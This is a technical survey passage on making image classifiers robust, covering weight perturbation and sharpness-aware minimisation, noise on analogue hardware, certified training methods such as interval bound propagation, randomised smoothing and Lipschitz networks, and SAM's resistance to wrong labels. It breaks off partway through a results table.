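Weight perturbation helps most late in training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised final robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.44% to 54.73%. In a similar experiment, it raised the best robust accuracy reached during training by only 2.6 points, from 52.79% to 55.39%. Robust accuracy can still decline with weight perturbation, as it did on SVHN, from a peak of 59.12% to 55.87% at the end of training. Stutz and colleagues also conclude that early stopping is still necessary, so the developer should keep testing on held-out images.

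### Random and selective weight perturbations

Random weight noise takes less compute than worst-case perturbations because it needs no extra gradient, but it is a poor substitute in adversarial training. Wu and colleagues had to make the noise about as large as the weights to get a loss surface as flat as worst-case perturbations gave at $\gamma = 0.005$. Random noise hardly changed robust accuracy below $\gamma = 0.3$, and from 0.6 upwards it reduced robust accuracy by making the network hard to train.

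As with input noise, a small worst-case perturbation changes the loss about $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as a typical random perturbation of the same length, where $d$ is now the number of weights. For 11 million weights, that is a factor of about 3,300. The measured gap is smaller, probably because the loss curves upward at larger distances. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2024) found that random noise had to be roughly 100 times as large as a worst-case perturbation to raise the loss of an ordinary network by the same amount. The failure of training with random noise to help is also a problem for the PAC-Bayes argument, because its bound concerns random noise.

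Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, kept the worst-case direction but divided attacked images into groups by their loss and perturbed the weights using one group at a time. Using only low-loss images was enough to stop robust overfitting, while using only high-loss images did not stop it and made the network less robust. This suggests that robust overfitting comes from memorising attacked images that the network already classifies with low loss.

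Their method therefore raises the loss only on attacked images whose loss is below a threshold. For CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 18% for the correct label. The search takes up to ten steps in the weights but stops when no image's loss is below the threshold. An update that uses all ten steps takes nearly twice as long as one in plain PGD training.

| Training method | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
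|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.52 | 55.47 | 52.18 |
| PGD, ordinary weight perturbation | 85.67 | 58.57 | 53.63 |
| PGD, selective weight perturbation | 86.86 | 62.87 | 54.61 |
| TRADES | 84.42 | 56.05 | 52.64 |
| TRADES, ordinary weight perturbation | 84.55 | 59.20 | 55.32 |
| TRADES, selective weight perturbation | 86.14 | 60.45 | 57.20 |

With PGD training, the selective method beats ordinary weight perturbation by 4.3 points against PGD attacks but by only 1.0 point against AutoAttack, so most of its advantage against PGD is specific to that attack. The improvement with TRADES training is more convincing, at 1.9 points against AutoAttack and 1.6 on clean images.

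### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The same idea works without attacks on the inputs. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss on clean data:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+v).$$

Over a short distance, the loss changes almost linearly, by $v\cdot g$, where $g$ is its gradient for the weights. The worst perturbation of length $\rho$ is then

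$$v = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The developer computes $g$, moves the weights by $v$, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. An exact derivative would also include terms for how $v$ depends on the weights, but Foret and colleagues leave them out. Accuracy fell when they included these terms in an initial test. Adversarial weight perturbation resembles SAM on attacked images, with a separate limit on the weight change in each layer. The extra gradient adds little computation to PGD training, but it doubles the computation for an ordinary update.

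SAM improves clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the test error of a large network from 2.2% to 1.6%, even though Foret and colleagues let the network without SAM train for up to twice as many passes. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAM raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 95.31% to 96.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.31% to 80.17% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the gain for a ResNet-50 was smaller, from 76.02% to 76.70%. SAM also helps when some training labels are wrong.

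Random noise is more competitive here than in adversarial training. On ImageNet, Li, Tao and colleagues reached 76.77% accuracy with plain random noise and 77.15% with SAM. Their improved method reached 78.04% by combining gradients at clean and randomly perturbed weights and using past gradients to scale the noise. Like SAM, it computes two gradients per update, but it can compute them in parallel.

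It is less clear why SAM works. Wang, Liu and colleagues expand the loss at the perturbed weights as

$$L(\theta+v)\approx L(\theta)+\rho\|g\|_2+\tfrac{1}{2}v^{\top}Hv,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. Flatness near a minimum depends on the last term, but they argue that the gradient term dominates for most of training. Their variant chooses $\rho$ at each step so that this middle term stays constant, and it raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 80.17% to 81.51%.

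Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, tested several explanations for SAM's benefit on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without altering the training images. Late in training, SAM averaged 80.5% on held-out images and ordinary training 76.7%. Replacing SAM's perturbation with a random one of the same length gave 76.5%, so the direction matters. Penalizing curvature directly helped, but less than SAM did. Han et al. applied those penalties only to the network's final layer, so the experiment doesn't rule out flatness as the explanation.

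### Do flat minima resist altered inputs?

A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so raising an input by 10% has the same effect as raising the weights applied to it by 10%. If the loss hardly changes when a layer's weights are perturbed, it should therefore also hardly change under some perturbations of that layer's inputs.

Training for flatness on clean data still gives little protection against an attacker. The SAM-trained networks of Wang, Liu and colleagues classified more than 96% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but SAM's accuracy was only 55.47% under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget. They don't report results for an ordinary network under the same attack, so SAM may have helped somewhat. However, adversarial training reaches about the same accuracy under PGD at the full 8/255.

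Flatness of the loss on attacked images is more informative about robustness than flatness on clean images. Stutz and colleagues measured how much the loss on attacked images rises when the weights move, repeating the attack after each move. Across many versions of adversarial training, networks whose loss rose less also had a lower loss on attacked test images. The relationship was stronger for random moves than for worst-case ones, although adversarial weight perturbation trains against worst-case moves. They say that one cannot expect flatness on clean images to track robustness.

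The measure of flatness also has to be relative to the size of the weights. A common measure, the largest eigenvalue of $H$, was 1,990 for one network. Scaling the weights up lowered it to 505 and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, but neither change affected the network's robustness.

The flattest network is not always the most robust, even when flatness is measured well. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the early-stopped network had the flattest surface but not the highest robust accuracy, because it had not fitted the training data well enough. Yu and colleagues found that large weight perturbations reduced robust accuracy. They suggest that resisting changes to its weights leaves the network less capacity to resist changes to its inputs.

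In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for flatness in the network's second-to-last layer and use it to bound how much the loss can vary as the input changes. The bound holds only near the original input, so flatness implies local but not global robustness. For the network to stay robust further away, the loss has to curve sharply as the input moves away from the data. They also find that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

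A two-class example shows how a wrong answer can be in a flat region. With cross-entropy, the curvature of the loss with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, but only about 0.0001 when $p$ is 99.99% or 0.01%. Small changes to the weights barely affect the curvature in either case, so flatness alone can't distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one. Weight perturbation helps adversarial training mainly by reducing overfitting to attacked images, and it can't replace the attacks.

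### Protecting the weights themselves

Sometimes the weights themselves need protection. Analogue chips can save energy by storing each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and doing the multiplication there. Circuit noise, manufacturing differences and gradual drift then change the weights. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, studied how to train networks for such hardware. They added Gaussian noise to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and scaled it to the largest weight in each filter, a small group of weights within a layer. The accuracies, in percent, at different noise levels were:

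| Training method | No noise | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.31 | 77.24 | 71.95 | 56.21 | 47.09 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.3$ | 80.27 | 79.12 | 76.82 | 66.51 | 52.93 |
| Random noise of 0.05 | 78.69 | 77.65 | 76.26 | 70.43 | 56.55 |
| Random noise of 0.08 | 77.05 | 76.24 | 75.15 | 70.96 | 61.36 |

SAM does best at the two lower noise levels, and random noise does better at the two higher ones. Training with more noise than the hardware will produce also helps. At a test noise level of 0.07, training with noise of 0.07 gave 59.39% accuracy, two points less than training with 0.08. Jacobson and colleagues support this with a PAC-Bayes bound in which stronger training noise raises the training loss but reduces another term. Training with stronger noise lowers accuracy by about two points when there is no noise at test time.

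Making SAM's perturbations too large lowers accuracy. At $\rho = 0.8$, accuracy fell to 72.34% without noise and 19.02% at a noise level of 0.07. Early in training, large worst-case perturbations push the network into flat regions where the gradients are too small for it to learn much. Jacobson and colleagues avoided this by starting with no perturbation and increasing it during training. At the 0.07 noise level, this raised the best accuracy from training with random noise from 61.36% to 65.27%, 18 points better than ordinary training. The best accuracy with SAM rose from 53.61% to 60.24%.

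They also found a parallel with robust overfitting. In ordinary training, accuracy under weight noise peaked partway through and then fell, while accuracy without noise kept rising. SAM only delayed this decline, but strong random noise prevented it, even when training continued well beyond the usual point.

Simulations of two kinds of memory gave similar results. Resistive memory (RRAM) causes errors about ten times as large as those of SONOS flash memory. On RRAM, accuracy was 65.61% with ordinary training, 68.42% for the best SAM network, and 74.33% with training that gradually increased random noise. On SONOS, accuracy was 79.31% with ordinary training and 80.84% for the best SAM network. The ordinary network also had 79.31% accuracy without noise, so SAM's lead on SONOS probably reflects its higher clean accuracy more than any protection against errors.

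Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits, also introduces errors. If 8-bit numbers cover the range between plus and minus the largest weight in a filter, the typical rounding error is about 0.002 of that weight. This is a tenth of the lowest noise level in the table, so special training is probably unnecessary. With 4 bits, the typical error is about 0.038, which lies between the noise levels of 0.03 and 0.05, where the ordinary network lost 7 to 23 points. The comparison is only rough because rounding errors are not random. The developer can apply the same rounding during training to let the network adjust to it.

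Unlike Gaussian noise, memory faults that flip bits cause a few very large errors. In an 8-bit weight, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by one step, but flipping the highest changes it by 128 steps, about as much as the largest weight in the filter. If each bit flips with a probability of 0.1%, more than 99% of the weights stay the same, yet the root-mean-square error is about 0.037 of the largest weight. Gaussian noise with the same root-mean-square error almost never changes a weight by as much as 128 steps. Flipping random bits during training would therefore simulate these faults better than adding Gaussian noise.

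Neither kind of noise represents an attacker who picks the most damaging bits or someone who fine-tunes a language model to undo its safety training.

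## Training for a provable guarantee

Almost all the robust accuracies in the previous sections are upper limits, because they count only the failures that an attack found. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an attack missing one. PGD with 200 steps and ten random starts found no perturbation of a handwritten 8 within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 that fooled a small network, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network read the digit as a 2.

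A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance of an input changes the model's prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate at a given budget. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, which is why *LiST* (2026) uses the two figures together. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that a certified prediction can still be wrong. If a model mislabels an image and the prediction has a certificate, the model gives the same wrong label to every image within the stated distance.

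Proving robustness exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the computation can grow exponentially with network size. Developers therefore train networks so that a faster proof method is likely to succeed.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works through the network layer by layer, computing for each unit a range that contains every value the unit could take under an allowed perturbation. If the ranges entering a linear layer have centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the ranges leaving it have centres $W\mu + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $W$ is the weight matrix, $b$ is the bias vector, and $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.

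Suppose the inputs are $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, and the first layer computes $z_1 = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.6$ and $z_2 = x_1 + x_2$.

1. **Linear layer.** The centres are 0.2 and 1.0. The half-widths are $0.1 \times (2+1) = 0.3$ and $0.1 \times (1+1) = 0.2$. So $z_1$ lies between −0.1 and 0.5, and $z_2$ between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. **ReLU.** Negative values become zero, so the first range shrinks to 0 to 0.5. The second stays the same.
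3. **Margin.** Let the correct label's lead over the other label be the second unit minus the first. It is 0.8 on the clean input. The lowest value that the ranges allow is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$, which is above zero, so no allowed perturbation changes the label.

The true worst case is 0.5, but IBP gives 0.3 because it treats the two units as independent. The first unit reaches 0.5 only when $x_1$ is 0.7, and the second falls to 0.8 only when $x_1$ is 0.5, so both can't happen at once. If a further 0.4 were subtracted from the margin, the true worst case would be 0.1 and the label would still be safe, but IBP would give −0.1 and the proof would fail.

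The slack can build up quickly with depth. For example, ten linear layers that each rotate a pair of values by 45 degrees make one and a quarter turns in total, so the true ranges end up as wide as they started. IBP widens its ranges by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at every layer, so its final ranges are 32 times too wide.

#### Training with the ranges

Gowal and colleagues made IBP useful by training networks to keep the ranges tight. They give the correct label the lowest score in its range and every other label the highest in its own, then compute the cross-entropy loss on those scores. This loss is at least as high as the true worst-case loss, which PGD can only match or underestimate. They train on a weighted average of this loss and the ordinary one, and increase the perturbation budget slowly from zero because training is otherwise unstable. Computing the ranges takes about as long as two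 forward passes, far less time than a ten-step attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 21.78% to 32.04%.

But keeping the ranges narrow restricts the weights more than robustness requires. CROWN-IBP gets tighter bounds by using IBP only for the intermediate layers and bounding the final scores with linear functions of the input, which account for inputs that several units share. In the example, the first unit is at most the linear function $\tfrac{5}{6}(z_1 + 0.1)$ over the range of $z_1$. Substituting this into the margin and minimising over the inputs gives exactly 0.5. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced the method, reports that CROWN-IBP consistently outperformed IBP, and that IBP sometimes failed to converge when the budget grew quickly.

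SABR, from *Certified Training* (2022), keeps the simple ranges but propagates them only for a small box around a harmful point found with PGD. With a half-width of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the worst such box in the example is centred on (0.68, 0.32) and gives a margin of at least 0.46. The training loss is no longer a true upper bound, because a worse point may lie outside the small box, so the guarantee has to come from a separate, sound verifier after training. According to *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024), the smaller errors reduce over-regularisation and improve both clean and certified accuracy. A related method, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on PGD images.

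#### Current results

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned all four methods with the same procedure and the same seven-layer type of network. They list two settings per method and budget. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent, for whichever setting had the higher certified accuracy:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
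|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The newer methods are clearly better at the small budgets. At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly changed, and plain IBP does as well as its successors when its settings are well tuned. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on the test set, as is common in this field. When they used separate validation images instead, the results at 2/255 were always worse.

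Looseness in the final proof explains little of the low certified accuracy at 8/255. The original SABR network had 35.25% certified accuracy at that budget and 35.70% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy is at most 0.45 points above the certified figure. The network really is less robust than a PGD-trained one, probably because its training restricts it heavily.

Final verification can also be slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,585 hours to verify their selected SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours and gave the same ranking of settings.

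### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. It does not track a perturbation through the network, called the base classifier, which can have any architecture but must classify noisy images accurately. Developers usually train it on such images, as in ordinary noise training, or remove the noise first with a diffusion model.

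Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the vote can be trusted. Let $p$ be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that the base classifier gives the top label to a noisy copy. The vote then can't change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

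The proof considers the base classifier that would be most helpful to an attacker. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Among all base classifiers that give the top label to a share $p$ of the original cloud, the worst one has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even for that classifier, the top label's share after the move is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

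In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves the top label with at least 91% of the vote, and one of length 1.16 could lower its share to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be proved from $p$ alone. The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 28.

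The same argument works for other kinds of noise, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends it to flipped training labels.

#### The cost of voting

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the developer estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and takes a statistical lower bound. The certificate therefore has some chance of being wrong, typically set at 0.1%. The sample size also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies in a sample get the same label, the lower bound on $p$ at that confidence level is about 0.9993, which gives a radius of $3.2\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius can't exceed about 1.60, however robust the classifier is. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 1.91.

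In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), computing a certificate from 10,000 noisy copies took 14.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a single consumer graphics card. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies, but it still needs a vote, because the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the base classifier.

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, clean accuracy was 67% with $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 44% with $\sigma = 1$. Diffusion denoisers have improved these figures, but accuracy still falls as the noise increases. With a denoiser and a ready-made classifier, Sun and colleagues report 74.4% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 56.0% at $\sigma = 1$.

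#### Choosing the noise for each input

Some images tolerate much more noise than others, so a single $\sigma$ is a compromise. But choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image can invalidate the guarantee, because Cohen and colleagues' proof compares the votes on the original and attacked images under the same noise, and an attack might change which noise level the system chooses.

Sun and colleagues proved that the certificate still holds if $\sigma$ stays constant within the certified region. In their method, dual randomised smoothing, a second network picks $\sigma$ from a short list, also by voting over noisy copies of the input. This vote gives a radius within which the choice of $\sigma$ can't change. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the classifier's, and the two chances of error add up. On CIFAR-10, the method took 22.58 seconds per image, about 60% longer than standard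 smoothing.

The ImageNet results, in percent, show certified accuracy at different ℓ2 radii:

| Noise level | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.5$ for all images | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| $\sigma = 1$ for all images | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| $\sigma$ chosen for each image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Choosing the noise level for each input helps only a developer who cares about both small and large radii. At radii up to 1.5, a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 does better than the dual method, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier for the dual method and not for fixed noise. At 2.0, a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certifies nothing, because the sample size limits its certified radius to 1.60. At that radius, a fixed $\sigma$ of 1 does better than the dual method. At 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the dual method has higher certified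 accuracy than the best earlier method that adapts the noise to the input, but at 2.0 it has lower.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast its scores can change. If $F(x)$ is the list of scores, then for any two inputs

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2.$$

Let $M$ be the margin, the top score minus the runner-up. When the scores move by a distance $s$, the margin can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,s$, which happens when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts. The prediction is therefore safe within an ℓ2 radius of

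$$R = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$ and top scores of 2.1 and 1.4, the radius is $0.7/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.49. The certificate is deterministic and takes one forward pass, because it depends only on the scores. Smoothing also relies on a Lipschitz limit. For a smoothed classifier, $\Phi^{-1}$ of a label's true probability changes at a rate of at most $1/\sigma$, a limit that comes from the noise because the network itself doesn't have one.

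A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a known $L$. Brau and colleagues give an example of an ordinary network that has a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from that image. A network with $L = 1$ has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

#### Keeping the constant small

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives an upper limit on $L$. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input, and a ReLU's constant is 1. In an ordinary network, the product is usually far too high to be useful. For example, if each of twenty linear layers can at most double an input's length, the limit is about a million, even if no input is stretched by every layer.

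Developers avoid this by making the linear layers orthogonal, so that they preserve all lengths. Rotations are orthogonal, so the ten rotations that inflated the IBP ranges 32-fold have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The developer can add a penalty that pushes the weights towards orthogonality, compute orthogonal weights from unconstrained parameters, or take each training step along the surface of orthogonal matrices. The penalty alone makes the weights only approximately orthogonal, so it doesn't guarantee the Lipschitz limit.

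The network also has to learn large margins, or its certificates will be valid but cover only tiny perturbations. One suitable loss is $\max(0, \sqrt{2}L\varepsilon - M)$, where $M$ is now the correct label's lead. This loss is zero once the certified radius reaches the budget $\varepsilon$.

#### Larger networks

Lipschitz-constrained networks used to be small and did badly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion parameters, training along the surface of orthogonal matrices and replacing convolutions with a fixed operation that shifts some values to neighbouring positions. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, the network reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters. A second network, trained for a radius of 36/255, reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. That radius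 is small, since changing a single pixel value by 36 brightness levels uses all of it.

Adding parameters alone does not always raise certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, increasing the parameter count from 64 million to 256 million raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting. With generated training images and 512 million parameters, clean accuracy rose to 92.7% and certified accuracy to 55.8%.

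Transformers remain difficult to certify. Standard attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

#### When the proof is right and the program is wrong

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and a correct value of $L$, so errors in the code that computes a certificate can make it invalid. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so stopping early gives an $L$ that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a check of one published certifier, in which a network appeared to be certified on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although there were adversarial examples within that radius. They also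 point out that LipNeXt's low-precision training makes its limit depend on the arithmetic of the whole system.

### Comparing the methods

The most comparable recent results are:

| Method | Data and budget | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Work per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 79.87 | 64.54 | Up to 1,000 seconds |
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.18 | 35.27 | Up to 1,000 seconds |
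| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.25$ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.50 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 10,000 noisy copies |
| LipNeXt, generated data | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 | One forward pass |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.5$ | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 10,000 noisy copies |
| Dual smoothing | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 74.0 | 48.0 | Two votes |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 41.0 | 22.4 | One forward pass |

For large images and ℓ2 changes, smoothing is much more accurate, partly because it uses large models that others had already trained. The ImageNet system combines a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, while Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt without extra data. On CIFAR-10, the two are much closer in accuracy, although LipNeXt's radius is slightly smaller.

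IBP is harder to compare with dual smoothing because it certifies against ℓ∞ changes rather than ℓ2 changes, but a rough conversion is possible. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74, so a certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 would cover it. Dual smoothing certifies only 8.83% of images at that radius, compared with about 35% for IBP and its successors at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 works just as poorly, since an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.03. The developer should choose the method that matches the norm of the threat.

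### When a certificate is worth its price

At the usual ℓ∞ budget, training for a provable guarantee greatly reduces clean accuracy. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training with averaged weights had 82.36% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.49% under AutoAttack. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 28 points lower, and its guaranteed accuracy is 35.27%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but for a developer who wants the highest accuracy under attack, MTL-IBP is the better choice only if they expect some unknown attack to push the PGD-trained network below about 35%.

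The case for training for a provable guarantee is stronger when the plausible changes are small, a single error could do serious harm and there is a useful fallback when the proof fails. A system for reading medical scans could accept predictions whose certified radius exceeds the expected disturbance and send the rest to a doctor. It would need to compute the radius quickly, which favours Lipschitz-constrained networks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies these networks to labelling every pixel of an image in a safety-critical setting, and reports only a limited increase in training time. The doctor would still need to check some of the accepted scans, because a stable prediction can be wrong.

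A certificate is of little use against an attacker who can exceed the perturbation budget, for example by cropping an image or putting a sticker on a road sign.

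## Training on data that may be mislabelled or poisoned

The training methods in the previous sections treat all training inputs as genuine and their labels as correct. How well they work on corrupted data depends on the kind of corruption. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, helps considerably with wrong labels. Adversarial training preserves clean accuracy when an attacker has slightly altered the training inputs, but the model may end up much less robust than the developer expects. Backdoors are harder to deal with, and no defence has proved reliable against all of them.

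### Wrong labels

Large networks can memorise wrong labels, but they usually learn the correct ones first. Early in training, the correctly labelled majority of images dominates the gradient. As the network fits these images, their gradients shrink and the mislabelled images start to dominate the updates. Accuracy on new images therefore peaks partway through training and then falls.

SAM raises the peak test accuracy that a network reaches when trained on mislabelled data. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, after giving 30% of the training images a random wrong label. The best test accuracy was 52.48% with ordinary training and 69.47% with SAM. They used a version of SAM that computes a separate weight perturbation for every image. Computing a single perturbation for a large batch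 usually gives little benefit over ordinary training.

#### Why SAM delays memorisation

The effect is easiest to see in a logistic model. Let $z$ be the margin by which the model favours the label it was given, so $z$ is negative if the model disagrees with that label. The example's pull on the weights is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. SAM's perturbation lowers the margin by a constant $C$, which is the length of the perturbation times the length of the input. This multiplies the example's pull by

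$$\frac{\sigma(-z+C)}{\sigma(-z)} = \frac{1+e^{z}}{1+e^{z-C}},$$

which increases with $z$. Suppose $C = 1$, a correctly labelled example has a margin of 3, and a mislabelled one has a margin of −3. SAM multiplies the first example's pull by 2.5 and the second's by only 1.03. The mislabelled example pulls about 20 times as hard as the correct one in ordinary training, but only about 8 times as hard with SAM. Correct examples therefore influence the weights for longer.

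Baek and colleagues observed the same reweighting in neural networks, but found that it explains very little of SAM's benefit. A network's gradient also has a second factor, which describes how the network's scores respond to changes in the weights. In a linear model this factor is the input, so SAM can't affect it. The best accuracy was 54.13% when the researchers applied SAM's perturbation only to the first factor, and 69.17% when they applied it only to the second, which is almost the same as with full SAM.

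For a two-layer linear network, they showed that perturbing the second factor is roughly equivalent to penalising the hidden activations and the final layer's weights. This keeps the scores small, so images that the network already classifies correctly still have a noticeable loss and keep influencing the weights, while the loss on mislabelled images can't grow very large. Adding such a penalty directly to ordinary training raised accuracy to 60.8%. That improvement is about half of SAM's, so the explanation is incomplete. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) proposes a different explanation, that SAM resists wrong labels by shrinking parts of the gradient. The paper's variant of SAM, SANER, shrinks them further.

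According to Baek and colleagues, accuracy peaks long before training converges, so the flatness of the final weights is not what matters. The developer still needs to stop near that peak, and can find it using held-out images even if some of their labels are wrong. Suppose 30% of the held-out labels in a ten-class task are wrong at random. A model that is right 70% of the time will match about 50% of these labels, and one that is right 60% of the time will match about 43%, so the better model still scores higher. This method may fail if annotators consistently confuse certain classes, because the model can learn the same mistakes.

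#### Compensating for wrong labels

SAM uses the given labels to choose its perturbation, so wrong labels distort the perturbation too. Xu, Deng and Pang (2026), in *NCSAM*, try to correct for this without removing or permanently relabelling any images. Each update of their method, noise-compensated SAM, has four steps:

1. Pick some images from the batch at random, favouring those whose two highest scores are close together.
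2. Temporarily give each of these images its highest-scoring label other than the current one, and compute the gradient of the loss on these false labels.
3. Add a multiple of this gradient to SAM's usual perturbation, and shorten the result if it exceeds SAM's limit.
4. Finish the update as in ordinary SAM, using the original labels.

The third step moves the weights away from values that would fit plausible wrong labels. Each update needs three gradients instead of SAM's two. The correction begins only after 50 passes through the data and then strengthens gradually, because early predictions do not reliably identify wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels, accuracy was 76.05% with a gradual correction and 53.57% with a constant one.

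The table shows the percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training with different shares of randomly wrong labels. It also includes results from *ASAM* (2021), which introduced a variant of SAM, and from the original SAM paper by Foret and colleagues. CTRR is one of the methods that select samples or correct labels.

| Source of the figures | Training method | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
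|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Ordinary | 85.94 | 70.25 | 48.50 | 28.91 |
| Xu and colleagues | SAM | 90.44 | 79.71 | 67.22 | 76.94 |
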